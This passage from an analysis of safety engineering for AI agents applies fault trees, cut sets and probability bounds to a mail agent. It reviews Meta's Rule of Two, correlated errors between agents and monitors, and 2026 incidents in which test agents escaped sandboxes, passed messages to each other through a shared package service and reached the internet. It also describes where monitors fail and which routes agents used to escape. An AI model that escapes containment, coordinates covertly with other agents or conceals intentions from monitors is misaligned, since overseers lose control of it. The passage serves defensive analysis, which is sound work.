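Meta describes three ways to apply this to an email assistant. The assistant can read mail only from trustworthy senders, work in a test environment without sensitive data, or send new mail only if the recipients are trusted or a person has checked the draft.

If the rule is read as a claim about combinations, it implies that no two features are enough to cause the most serious harm. Willison objected that an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do damage even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second feature covers access to every sensitive system, not only private data, so an agent without it can change only things that do not matter to its user's security. Meta also changed the label on the pairs in its diagram from "safe" to "lower risk".

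The reply preserves the rule by making it nearly true by definition, because an agent that cannot access anything important cannot do important damage. The rule is still useful as a checklist, but the difficult part is now deciding which systems are sensitive. For example, a shared test server that seems unimportant can become sensitive when someone copies a password onto it.

The Rule of Two also lets an agent have all three features if a person or another reliable check supervises it. If the mail agent relied on approval alone, without its label check, an inattentive approver would be a single point of failure. An agent can therefore comply with the rule and still not satisfy the claim that no single fault causes the hazard. Meta gives the example of a user who confirms a warning blindly, and recommends several layers of defence.

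Approvers may fail more often than the word "fault" suggests. Anthropic recruited 1,053 paid developers and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the developers refused it. Anthropic had an interest in this result, because it was presenting auto mode as the alternative and calculated that auto mode would have blocked 89% of the commands. But unless the result is far off, a cautious analyst would assume that unread approvals will happen, like the rain in the cellar example.

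Meta allows an agent to change which two features it has during a session. For example, it may browse the web first and then gain access to internal systems once it has permanently lost the ability to communicate. A search of the transition system would show that this prevents data theft, because the agent gets the private data only after it can no longer send it out. But the attacker's text is still in the agent's context, and if the agent can write to the internal systems, it could follow an instruction to delete something there. The switch must therefore also remove write access, which Meta's short description of the example omits.

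### An agent that chooses its own tools

Both rules describe the features an agent has at the time of the check, but an agent that can add tools may acquire the missing feature later. Willison criticises the Model Context Protocol for encouraging users to combine tools from different sources, because no vendor can foresee the combinations. A single tool can also have all three features, as the tool in the GitHub leak did.

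The problem becomes harder when the agent chooses which tools or software to use. Doshi and colleagues note that some people envision agents that discover tools in an open market. Willison gives a more ordinary example. A coding agent follows a software package's instructions to fetch some files with a second package before running the tests. The second package is malicious and sends out all the data it can find. The command looks like normal preparation, and he doubts that any version of auto mode could catch it. In the formal model, the second package starts as part of the environment and becomes part of the system when the agent runs it.

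A safety case must define the system's boundary. According to *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026), engineers usually draw this boundary so that the system consists mostly of parts the designer controls. If the boundary is too narrow, some risks for which the designer is responsible go unaddressed, and if it is too wide, the designer has to answer for risks they cannot influence. For an agent that installs packages, a boundary drawn before the task may be too narrow by the end, but one that includes every package the agent might install would contain code written by thousands of strangers.

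Engineers also state an operational design domain, the environmental conditions under which they claim the system is safe. For an aircraft brake, this might be a range of temperatures and runway surfaces. The mail agent's domain, "customers write about their orders", describes most of its mail but does not stop other mail from arriving. Long adds that safety engineers usually concentrate on intended use and leave adversarial use aside. Both can occur in the same run of the mail agent, when an employee uses it exactly as intended and it reads a mail written by an adversary.

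An agent's operating domain can still be meaningful if it limits what the agent can access instead of describing the content it may encounter. For example, separate software can enforce the condition "The agent contacts only these five sites and runs no downloaded code." OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) likewise advises security teams to keep an agent's tasks within permitted bounds and warns that a valid credential does not establish which actions are authorised.

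Enforcement of the operating domain has to cover every route to a restricted input. Google's Antigravity refused by default to open certain protected files, but its language model, after meeting this restriction, identified a general command-line tool that could read the same files. The restriction applied to only two tools, although the operating domain was supposed to apply to the whole agent.

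### A scientific problem or an engineering one?

Long, a doctoral student among the safety assurance researchers at the University of York, doubts that the established methods work for advanced AI systems. He thinks anyone who tries to apply them to a highly capable system immediately runs into unsolved scientific problems from agent foundations, a field that seeks a basic theory of what agents are and how they reason. Drawing the system's boundary may be one of these problems. Engineers draw it around what the designer controls, but a system that acquires tools, copies itself or persuades people to help it can change what belongs inside. Without a theory of where an agent ends, engineers cannot tell whether their boundary contains what they want to make safe.

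Feakins and colleagues, also at York, want AI developers to follow safety engineering more closely. The best engineering reply to Long comes from Doshi and colleagues, who avoid the difficult questions by choosing narrow agents with a single task. They argue that such agents are more feasible to secure, and accept less autonomy and usefulness in return for stronger guarantees. The analysis can then set its boundary at a fixed list of tools and allow everything beyond it, including the language model, to behave arbitrarily. Engineers can therefore assess the claim "no customer record leaves through these tools" without a theory of agents.

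This reply is convincing for the mail agent if the tools are its only way to affect the world. It does not refute Long, whose argument concerns highly capable systems. Doshi and colleagues themselves consider general-purpose agents difficult to secure, because their wide scope makes it hard to say precisely what safety requires. They would give agents very little autonomy in some high-stakes settings and exclude them from others.

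Developers who want a general agent anyway can apply the same reasoning to the sandbox around it. Engineers can check the claim "this sandbox contains no customer records and no passwords" without predicting what the agent will do. Willison reached a similar position after reading Anthropic's figures, and wants to find a productive way to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Such a sandbox limits what an attacker can steal, but it excludes the private mail, customer records and payment systems that people most want a general agent to handle.

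## Can fault combinations in an agent be given probabilities?

An analysis that assumes strangers can write anything to an agent produces a list of dangerous fault combinations. This list is enough to test a claim such as "no single fault leaks a record". Testing a claim such as "the chance of a leak is below one in a million per year" also requires probabilities, which engineers routinely calculate for aircraft. The same arithmetic can be applied to agents, but it assumes that each fault has a stable probability and that faults occur independently, and both assumptions are often wrong for agents.

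### From cut sets to one number

Suppose that in a given task, the mail agent's missing label (L), inattentive approver (A) and wide allowlist (W) are each present with probability 0.01. If the faults are independent, the probability of a cut set is the product of its faults' probabilities. {W} therefore has probability 0.01, and {L, A} has probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.

Adding these two figures counts the tasks with all three faults twice, so the calculation subtracts them once:

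0.01 + 0.0001 − 0.000001 = 0.010099

The redesigned agent, which also sends fetch requests through the label check, has the minimal cut sets {L, A} and {L, W}:

0.0001 + 0.0001 − 0.000001 = 0.000199

The overlap is one in a million here too. Multiplying the probabilities of the two sets would give too small a number because it would count L twice.

Thousands of cut sets have too many overlaps to subtract one by one. Bozzano and colleagues store the cut sets in a binary decision diagram and split the calculation on one fault at a time. For a fault with probability p, they multiply the hazard's probability with the fault present by p and its probability with the fault absent by 1 − p, then add the results. For the redesigned agent, splitting on L gives 0.01 × 0.0199 + 0.99 × 0, which is again 0.000199.

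By this calculation, the redesign makes a leak about 50 times less likely. Strictly, the calculation gives the probability that the safeguards would let a record out. A leak also requires the language model to request the record, which the arbitrary-output assumption treats as certain.

### Stopping before the list is complete

A search that runs out of time has found only some of the cut sets, so a probability calculated from them may be too low. Bozzano and colleagues therefore keep a lower and an upper bound on the hazard's probability, starting at 0 and 1. Each new minimal cut set raises the lower bound by the probability of the fault combinations it adds. The upper bound falls when the search finishes all sets of a given size. Any combination of that size or smaller that contains no known cut set must then be harmless, and the upper bound becomes 1 minus the total probability of these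 harmless combinations.

For the redesigned mail agent, the search first checks single faults and finds no cut set. The probability that the agent has at most one fault is 0.999702, so the hazard's probability is at most 0.000298. After the search checks pairs of faults, the upper and lower bounds on the hazard's probability both equal 0.000199.

The wheel-brake model shows how much time this can save. These are the bounds for the unfinished search described earlier:

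| Search complete up to | New cut sets | Time | Lower bound (× 10⁻¹⁰) | Upper bound (× 10⁻¹⁰) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| order 2 | 6 | 4 s | 4.49998 | 47.85686 |
| order 3 | 627 | 28 s | 4.50520 | 4.53682 |
| order 4 | 629 | 97 s | 4.50520 | 4.50522 |

After order four, the bounds differed by about four parts in a million. In the rest of the hour, the search found tens of thousands of sets of order five, but they changed neither bound in any of the 11 digits the paper prints. For another hazard, 13 single faults found in under five seconds accounted for more than 99.99% of the probability.

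The method bounded the probability less tightly for a hazard whose smallest cut sets had six faults. The upper bound remained more than three million times the lower one, although even the upper bound was below one in 10²¹.

The bounds usually meet quickly because brake components rarely fail, so the chance of five failing together is tiny. An agent's parts may be much less reliable. With 100 independent faults, each with probability 0.01, five or more would be present in about 0.3% of tasks, and a search that stopped after combinations of four could leave all of that 0.3% undecided.

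The bounds also cover only the error from stopping early. Domain experts estimated the probabilities of the brake faults, and Bozzano and colleagues assumed the faults were independent, leaving common causes outside the scope of their paper. If the estimates or the independence assumption are wrong, the true probability may lie outside the bounds.

### Faults that someone wants to happen

The 0.01 for a missing label might come from an audit that found one record in a hundred missing its label. That is a reasonable estimate for the records the agent handles in ordinary work, but an attacker may be able to ensure that L is present by choosing an unlabelled record or getting the agent to copy a labelled one into a new document without a label.

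The table shows how this and other changes affect the two designs. Unless stated otherwise, each fault has probability 0.01 and the faults are independent.

| Assumption | Original agent | Redesigned agent |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary faults, one task | 0.0101 | 0.000199 |
| an attacker can always cause L | 0.0199 | 0.0199 |
| an attacker can always cause W | 1 | 0.01 |
| the approver passes 86.4% of dangerous mails | 0.0186 | 0.0087 |
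| 1,000 tasks, with all faults redrawn each time | above 0.9999 | 0.18 |

The redesign gives no benefit against an attacker who controls the label, because either of the other faults is then enough on its own in both designs. It helps by a factor of 100 against an attacker who can get a site onto the allowlist, for instance by registering an expired domain that is still listed. This difference cannot be seen in an average over ordinary traffic.

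In Anthropic's experiment, 86.4% of developers did not refuse the dangerous command. People who approve customer mail may do better or worse, but assuming 0.01 would be hard to justify without a test.

The last row shows why a probability needs a unit, such as "per task". If the faults are drawn anew for each task, 0.000199 per task becomes 1 − (1 − 0.000199)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 18%, over 1,000 tasks. If they are fixed from the start, the probability stays at 0.000199 for any number of tasks. The mail agent is in between, because a bad allowlist entry stays until someone removes it, while the approver's attention varies from mail to mail. Drawing W once and the other two faults for every task gives about 10%. Strangers can also raise the number of tasks by sending more mail.

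### Safeguards that fail together

Suppose two safeguards each fail with probability 0.01. If they are independent, they fail together with probability 0.0001. Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from one shared event. That event has probability 0.001 and defeats both, and each safeguard also fails by itself with probability 0.009:

0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.00108

The shared event makes joint failure almost 11 times as likely as a calculation assuming independence predicts. Adding a third safeguard exposed to the same event would only reduce the probability of joint failure to about 0.0010, so the money would be better spent on removing the shared event.

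In the redesigned mail agent, a careless data import that strips labels and resets the allowlist is a shared event of this kind. If it causes a tenth of each safeguard's failures, the probability of a leak rises from 0.000199 to about 0.0012.

The nuclear industry estimates such shared fractions from experience. For the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), staff at Idaho National Laboratory search equipment failure reports for common causes and enter what they find in a database. The NRC groups components likely to fail from the same cause, usually because they have a similar mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment.

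An agent and a monitor that run on the same language model belong in such a group because they come from the same developer, receive the same updates, and may read the same text from a stranger. There is no comparable failure database for agents, but researchers have measured how often language models make mistakes together.

### An agent and its monitor

If the company replaces the human approver with a language model that reads outgoing mail, that model's overall error rate matters less than how often it errs when the agent has also erred.

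*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) ran two agents on the same small model through 6,000 retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy, and scored the answers with ordinary code. The agents failed 39.4% and 37.2% of the tasks. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of tasks, but both failed on 36.3%. The second agent failed on 92% of the tasks that the first failed.

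Even with a different model from another company, the second agent failed in 87% of those cases. It worked from the first agent's output, so it may have inherited some errors. However, Bhardwaj and colleagues found the same pattern in smaller tests where the agents never saw each other's work. Using a different model consistently reduced the association between the agents' failures, but choosing that model from a different company made no consistent further difference.

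These agents completed tasks and did not check each other. *Verification Mirage* (2026) is closer to the monitoring case because it had models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images, without knowing which model had written them. The judges were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own, even after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were.

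More capable models still tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

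Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a similar pattern in newer models. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no association and 1 means errors on exactly the same items. The models made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

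For two equally reliable safeguards that rarely fail, this correlation is close to the fraction of failures they share. If each fails with probability 0.01 and the correlation is 0.56, the probability that both fail would be about 0.0056, five times the result for a shared fraction of one tenth. This is only an illustration, because the judges erred more than 1% of the time, and a correlation measured at one error rate may not hold at another.

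A weaker monitor can be the better choice if its errors are less correlated with the agent's. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, the six strongest models were wrong 11% of the time on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.44. Five small open-weight models were wrong 34% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the strong models. These averages imply that two strong models would both be wrong on about 5.5% of items, compared with about 4.8% for a strong and a weak model. The weak model would also raise many more false alarms, which could wear out the people who handle them.

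Adding more monitors has limited value for the same reason. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how well nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time.

Some shared errors occur because certain items are hard for every model, though Kohli found that difficulty explained only a small part of the gap. The reason hardly matters for a safety case, because an attacker can look for the hard items. Separating the monitor from the agent's reasoning may help, but *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) leaves open whether separate contexts are enough or the models must also differ. A company can investigate this for its own system by planting dangerous emails and counting how many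 get past both the agent and the monitor, a number it can't get by multiplying their separate error rates.

### Learning probabilities from an agent's runs

Another approach is to estimate the whole agent's behaviour from its past runs. A probabilistic model checker then uses this estimate to calculate how likely a run is to reach a given state. An ordinary model checker determines only whether any run can reach that state.

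*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025), a workshop paper, describes a program that calculates probabilities about an agent's behavior while the agent is working. Developers define the agent's possible states by hand. The program records each action as a move from one state to another, updates its estimate of how often each action leads to each state, and periodically passes the resulting model to Storm, a probabilistic model checker. If a calculated probability crosses a limit, the program can raise an alarm or trigger a response.

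The paper's example is an agent that repairs software, with states such as "collect information" and "try to fix the bug". Storm can calculate the maximum probability of a successful repair and the expected number of further cycles. A very high expected number suggests that the agent is stuck in a loop and that someone should stop it.

The model is a Markov decision process, in which the agent chooses an action and chance determines the result. The maximum probability of success is the probability when the agent always makes the best choice, which may be too optimistic. For a hazard, the maximum is cautious because it is the probability when the agent makes the worst choices. An engineer could use this for the mail agent by leaving the language model's choices open, as in the arbitrary-output assumption, and assigning probabilities only to faults such as a missing label.

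A model learned only from past runs is less conservative. If the agent has never put a record into a web address, the model lacks that action and Storm cannot take it into account. Koohestani acknowledges that checking a running system proves nothing about paths nobody has observed. The paper is a proof of concept and reports no measurements of the predictions' accuracy.

In *ProbGuard*, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025) tested a similar monitor on a simulated household agent. They learned a model from 30 runs of each task and used it to predict the probability that the agent would stay safe. Without the monitor, 40.6% of runs were unsafe. When the monitor stopped the agent whenever that probability fell below 0.9, 2.6% of runs were unsafe, but task completion fell from 59.4% to 10.4%. When the monitor warned the agent instead, 14.1% of runs were unsafe and task completion was 47.7%.

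These results support using the monitor as a safeguard, but not quoting its probabilities in a safety case. Wang and colleagues calculate that estimating the probability of staying safe to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, would take between 530 and 100,000 runs of the household tasks, but they used 30. An error of 0.1 is about 500 times as large as the mail agent's figure of 0.000199. Showing with 95% confidence that the true figure is no higher than 0.000199 would take about 15,000 independent runs without a leak.

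Thirty runs provide especially little information about events that did not happen. To avoid giving these events a probability of zero, the method adds one imaginary observation to every move that the developers consider possible. If the agent has left a state 30 times, always by the same exit out of two, the unused exit gets a probability of 1/32, or about 3%. That figure comes from the correction and provides almost no information about the agent.

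The method also assumes that the next step depends only on the current state. If the mail agent's state recorded the current request but not whether a customer record is loaded, the method would group harmless fetches with dangerous ones, and more runs would not correct this mistake.

### When past frequencies help

Past frequencies are informative when there are many comparable cases, the system has not changed since, and nobody benefits from making the next case different. Missing labels in ordinary work can meet these conditions. If an auditor draws 300 records at random and finds a label on every one, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% lack one. The company can similarly estimate the approver's error rate by planting test mails.

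Prompt injection does not meet the conditions. In the test against Anthropic's models, none of 720 attempts succeeded. That would put the success rate below about 0.4% if the attempts were independent samples of future attacks. But they came from only 72 scenarios, and counting each scenario once raises the limit to about 4%. Neither limit applies to an attacker who keeps changing the text until something works.

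For faults like this, the list of cut sets is more useful than a probability. It can still show that one design is at least as safe as another. Any combination of faults that defeats the redesigned mail agent also defeats the original, so the redesign cannot make a leak more likely, whatever the fault probabilities and however the faults depend on each other. If each fault has probability 0.01 and nothing is known about their dependence, the probability of a leak is between 0.01 and 0.02 for the original and between 0 and 0.01 for the redesign.

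Engineers can also use the list to see what happens if an attacker controls a fault, by treating that fault as always present and removing it from every cut set. If an attacker controls the label, the redesigned agent is left with the cut sets {A} and {W}, each a single point of failure.

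## How can anyone know that the model matches the running system?

The redesigned mail agent's cut sets, {L, A} and {L, W}, are properties of a formal model in which a record can leave by mail or by fetch. The model checker analyzes only this model, so people have to compare the model with the real agent, and repeat the comparison because the agent may change soon after the analysis.

In 2026, agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic accessed outside systems that their operators had meant to keep out of reach. The companies' accounts are the best evidence so far of how mismatches between a model and the running system arise.

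### Correct proofs about the wrong system

A model can omit a communication channel that exists in the running system. ChatGPT displays interactive pages in a sandboxed frame that should keep their code away from the user's account. In October 2026, Willison described how Parameter Labs had found a way out of the frame. A library for typing mathematics, loaded in the surrounding page, accepted messages from any frame, including the sandboxed one. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw. An engineer modelling the frame and the account would have had little reason to include that library.

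A tool can also do more than its description suggests. Snowflake's Cortex agent could run a file-display command without human approval because Snowflake had listed the command as safe. But the command could contain other commands, including ones that ran malicious software. Similarly, the radiotherapy machine's library did not behave as documented.

A model of the system can be accurate but too coarse. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) discusses a booking agent whose permissions specified which functions it could call but not whose reservations it could change. A proof that this agent called only permitted functions would hold even if it changed a stranger's booking.

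Replacing the language model can undermine a safety case even if nothing else changes. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for very long tasks. Earlier models had stopped and returned to the user when a sandbox blocked them, but the new one often kept trying, and in one case it found a vulnerability in its sandbox after an hour. A safety case based on tests of the earlier models might have implicitly relied on their tendency to stop. An analysis under the arbitrary-output assumption would not have counted that tendency as a safeguard.

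### The layers that failed in July

OpenAI's July tests ran in sandboxes that were supposed to keep the agents off the internet and separate from one another. The agents could install software through a package service that OpenAI hosted internally, and that service had internet access so it could download packages. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes the state of each layer:

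| Protection | State during the incident | Possible entry in a fault model |
|---|---|---|
| Separation between agents | many used one package service with a shared credential | none needed, because agents could leave files for each other with everything working |
| Network boundary | refused a direct connection, but the package service offered a way around it | the package service carries out improper requests |
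| Safeguards used in released products | switched off for the tests | none, because the layer was absent |
| Alarms | staff investigated alerts on 27 June and 5 July, but testing continued or soon resumed | an alarm does not lead to a stop |

For the hazard "separate agents exchange messages", the minimal cut set was empty, because the agents first did this with the credential OpenAI had given them, without exploiting a vulnerability. For the hazard "an agent reaches the internet", the package service was a single point of failure. Some of its vulnerabilities were previously unknown, so nobody could have listed them as faults in advance. But a fault variable for improper requests would have covered them all, because the analysis does not require knowing how a component fails.

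Engineers would plausibly have included that variable. OpenAI had designed the controls to address unauthorized outbound traffic, prohibited destinations and poor visibility of a model's network activity, and those concerns are a reason to ask what happens if the service at the boundary misbehaves. Communication between agents was not among the stated risks, so an analysis based on them would probably have missed that hazard. Both judgments are made with hindsight.

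OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports, however, that by late May an internal team had observed an agent using the message board and instances of disallowed internet access, so including both hazards no longer required foresight. The leaders who handled the July response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. The security team rebuilt the package service, and testing resumed before the company understood the wider implications. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. A fault model would have helped only if someone had passed these observations to the people maintaining it.

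Anthropic's case was simpler. Willison quotes its review of 141,006 test runs, which found three incidents involving six runs. According to its instructions, the language model was in a simulation without internet access, but it had access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner. In one incident, the fictional target had the same name as a real company.

Here there was no network barrier, and a sentence in the instructions could not replace one. The open network alone made the hazard reachable, and a fault model would very plausibly have included it as a fault, since the test depended on the network being closed.

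### Would a better sandbox have been enough?

In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University writing as an outsider to AI safety, criticizes OpenAI for taking no action after the late-May observation and for rebuilding the package service without fixing a known flaw in its operating system. He also warns that the incidents that operators have published may be only part of the total, because outside investigators keep finding traces of further agent activity.

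His larger concern is what agents can pass to each other. In a passage Willison quotes, Green points out that agents in separate sandboxes left instructions in a shared package cache, which changed what the recipients did. If the cache is replaced by email or a shared document, and the test runs by personal agents, all the conditions for a self-spreading attack are present. OpenAI researchers have shown that models will pass on such instructions, though Green notes that nobody has yet seen this happen outside a laboratory.

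A proof about the mail agent alone may model too small a system. The agent could forward a harmful instruction to another company's agent without sending a customer record. Every message would go through a permitted tool, and "out" would remain false.

Others put more of the blame on poor construction. The chief executive of the software company Coder argues in TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* that a properly configured sandbox would have led to a very different outcome. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, also quoted by Willison, thinks even a freely available model from 2025 could escape most networks this way. In The Stack, a critic named Keirstead proposed that agents ask outside operators for packages, which the operators would place in a read-only location. That would remove both the message board in the package service and the route to the internet.

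The evidence supports both explanations, since the agents found new vulnerabilities but also benefited from a shared credential and an online service. Which mattered more makes little difference to fault analysis. If compromising one service can give access to the internet, the design has a single point of failure, however much skill the compromise takes.

### OpenAI's layers in November

By November, OpenAI had concluded that sandboxing should not be the only means of containing highly capable models. It describes training models without live internet access, in sandboxes that restrict their privileges. The sandboxes run inside virtual machines, and a network perimeter cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. The company also relies on monitoring, alignment (training the model to behave as intended) and system-level controls.

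OpenAI's mix of safeguards changes as a model moves towards release. During research, the company depends more on sandboxing and monitoring because it cannot yet trust the model's alignment. IT之家 reports that once employees use the model, it can reach more of the internet, the company's Slack messages and its code. Protection then depends more on alignment, system-level controls and live monitoring.

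This is a sensible response to the loss of strict containment, but it changes what a safety case can claim, because a case that assumes arbitrary output cannot count alignment as a safeguard. OpenAI acknowledges that a model is easier to monitor when its intention to cheat appears in its reasoning. A model that conceals such an intention is a common cause of failure, because it defeats alignment and weakens monitoring at the same time. OpenAI named independence between controls as a lesson from July, but independence is harder to achieve between alignment and monitoring than between a virtual machine and a network perimeter.

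### Replaying a run

Engineers can keep the test they built from a counterexample and run it again after each change. This detects whether a change has reopened a route they had repaired, but it cannot detect a route that was never in the model.

An incident can be replayed using a recording of the agents' actions, so that only the safeguards change. OpenAI did this with the July incident, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In the replay, its expanded monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face, which would have been enough time to intervene. But OpenAI had already used its investigation to tune monitoring to the behaviour in this incident, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the monitoring would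 detect a different one.

The other option is to recreate the situation and let the model act again. OpenAI tried this with a small set of earlier cases involving its long-running model. The new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and the company judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. But it cautions that the model may not repeat an action, because its output is partly random and the reconstruction is imperfect. So if nothing goes wrong in a replay, the safeguard may have worked, or the model may not have attempted anything that would test it.

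### Breaking the system on purpose

Fault injection compares the model's predictions with the real software. For the redesigned mail agent, testers can remove a label, make the approver's step accept everything, and add their own site to the allowlist, separately and together. In each case, they send an invented record by mail and by fetch. The formal model predicts these results:

| Faults switched on | Test mail | Test fetch |
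|---|---|---|
| none, or L, A or W alone | stopped | stopped |
| A and W | stopped | stopped |
| L and A | gets out | stopped |
| L and W | stopped | gets out |
| L, A and W | gets out | gets out |

According to the formal model, the record should leak in four of the 16 tests. If it leaks in any of the other 12, the model is too optimistic. A predicted leak that does not occur also needs an explanation, so testers should not stop after confirming that single faults do no harm.

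The tests still cover only the routes and faults that somebody listed. Ziv Karliner, chief executive of the vendor Pillar Security, argues in SC Media that testing should follow an agent's output to every system that may trust it or act on it. His company's researchers had studied seven sandbox escapes in popular coding tools, which happened because restricted agents interacted with trusted software outside the sandbox. Karliner also recommends testing what happens when a task is blocked or a tool fails. AgentCheck does part of this by altering tool replies.

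Testers need a copy of the system that contains no real customer records and cannot send anything to outsiders, because a team that deliberately disables safeguards can cause the leak it is looking for. The 2026 incidents happened during tests.

### Checking the configuration

A program can read the live allowlist, network rules and credentials every few minutes and compare them with the values in the formal model. This would catch fault W soon after an administrator made the mistake. It would miss a setting that nobody had listed and software that ignores a correct setting.

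Testing whether a network block works is safer than only reading the setting. A small program inside the sandbox can regularly try to contact a server that the company controls. If it connects, the model doesn't match the running system, whatever the configuration file contains. Such a test would probably have revealed the open network at Anthropic's partner before the first run. It would have caught OpenAI's September flaw only if it had included name lookups as well as ordinary connections.

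Coder's chief executive recommends a public taxonomy, still under review, that scores how strongly a sandbox enforces each restriction. An instruction telling a model it has no internet access would score 0. At level 1, the agent's own process can ignore the restriction. At level 2, software enforces it but an operator can change it, and at level 3, the operating system's kernel enforces it irreversibly. Level 2 restrictions most need repeated checks, because a single edit can make a proof outdated.

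The taxonomy scores each layer separately, like a table of individual failure modes. Two sandboxes with excellent scores could still share a package service, so the scores cannot replace a search for fault combinations.

### Watching the assumptions while the agent runs

A monitor can look for misbehaviour or for the failure of an assumption in the proof. Business Today describes OpenAI's monitoring mainly as a search for misbehaviour. Probes look for patterns in a model's internal activity, other models review its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the full transcript. This kind of monitoring requires some idea of what bad behaviour looks like.

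Monitoring an assumption can be simpler. Rushby proposed deriving run-time monitors from the safety case. The mail agent's proof assumes that all effects pass through the modelled interface, so a monitor could check that every connection leaving the agent's computer matches a recorded tool call. An unmatched connection would show that the model has omitted a route, even if nobody knows how the agent found it. The monitor would still miss leaks hidden inside permitted calls and channels that don't cross a monitored boundary.

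OpenAI's Control Room, introduced in November, includes a check of this kind. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. Before a model produces output, the software running it asks a central service whether the job is still authorized. If that service fails, all requests are refused. This protects against a failure of the service but not against a model that runs outside it, so OpenAI also continually checks for models that bypass the system, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

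A link to an approved safety case does not show that its assumptions still hold. Stopping the language model also does not stop everything it has started. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the research process may keep running after the model's output is cut off, so a program the agent launched earlier might finish its work. CIOL also points out that OpenAI has published no independent performance results and no false-alarm figures.

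The 35-second limit starts only when someone or something orders a stop. In September, monitoring took up to 15 minutes to flag the model's internet access, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. That is fast enough to interrupt a day-long intrusion, but too slow to stop a leak that takes one request.

### What AgentVerify measured

AgentVerify, a tool described in an April 2026 preprint, checks agents against rules about the order of events, such as "no high-risk tool call before approval". Like the mail-agent analysis, it lets the language model choose its actions freely. In the main experiment, the researchers recorded an agent's actions and tested whether the tool recognized violations in the recordings. Despite the tool's name and the preprint's references to model checking, this experiment did not test whether model checking works on real agents.

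The tool was correct on 13 of 15 scenarios (86.67%), compared with 12 (80.00%) for a simpler method that checks each action separately. The researchers found no statistically significant difference, and repeating the test with three random seeds gave the same accuracy each time. They wrote both the synthetic scenarios and the rules.

In the experiment, analysis of complete recordings detected every violation classed as catastrophic. The tool's live monitor did badly on these violations because they spanned more steps than its time window covered. A monitor that must decide quickly may therefore miss a slow sequence that is clear in the full record, but the full record is available only after the harm has happened.

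None of this shows that a formal model matches a deployed agent. A person must translate logged events into the states used in the tool's rules, and the tool cannot check events missing from the log. In the July incident, a file left for another agent might have appeared in such a log as ordinary use of the package service.

Recordings can test the match more directly. Engineers can use the model checker to determine whether the formal model could have produced each recorded run. If a recording showed an invented record reaching the testers' website while the label and allowlist were both correct, the mail agent's model would have to be wrong, because it has no such run. Agreement on a thousand recordings supports the model only for the behaviour those recordings contain.

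### After each change

A company can store the exact versions of the policy, the tools and the surrounding software with the proof, and refuse to start the agent if any of them has changed. This catches a replaced library or an edited allowlist before it can cause harm. Reusing earlier results, as in the A320 analyses, makes it more practical to repeat the analysis often.

Keeping a model matched to the running system is difficult because the system changes so often. Raj reports that OpenAI placed Control Room's stop mechanism in the software that runs its models because research jobs are decentralized and change too often to host critical protections. The same reasoning favours proving properties of a small, stable gate instead of every job behind it. Permissions can also grow quickly. Anthropic writes in *How we contain Claude across products* that a year earlier it would have rejected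 giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine. An analysis from the previous year would describe an agent with much less access.

Upgrading the language model does not affect a proof that already allows any tool call, but the new model may find a way around the modelled interface. The company should therefore repeat the attacks on the sandbox after each upgrade, even when it has no reason to rerun the model checker.

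Some changes happen outside the company and don't alter any stored version. A partner may open its network, or someone else may register an allowlisted domain after it expires. Rerunning the analysis would give the same reassuring result, so the company also has to keep testing its assumptions about these external systems directly.
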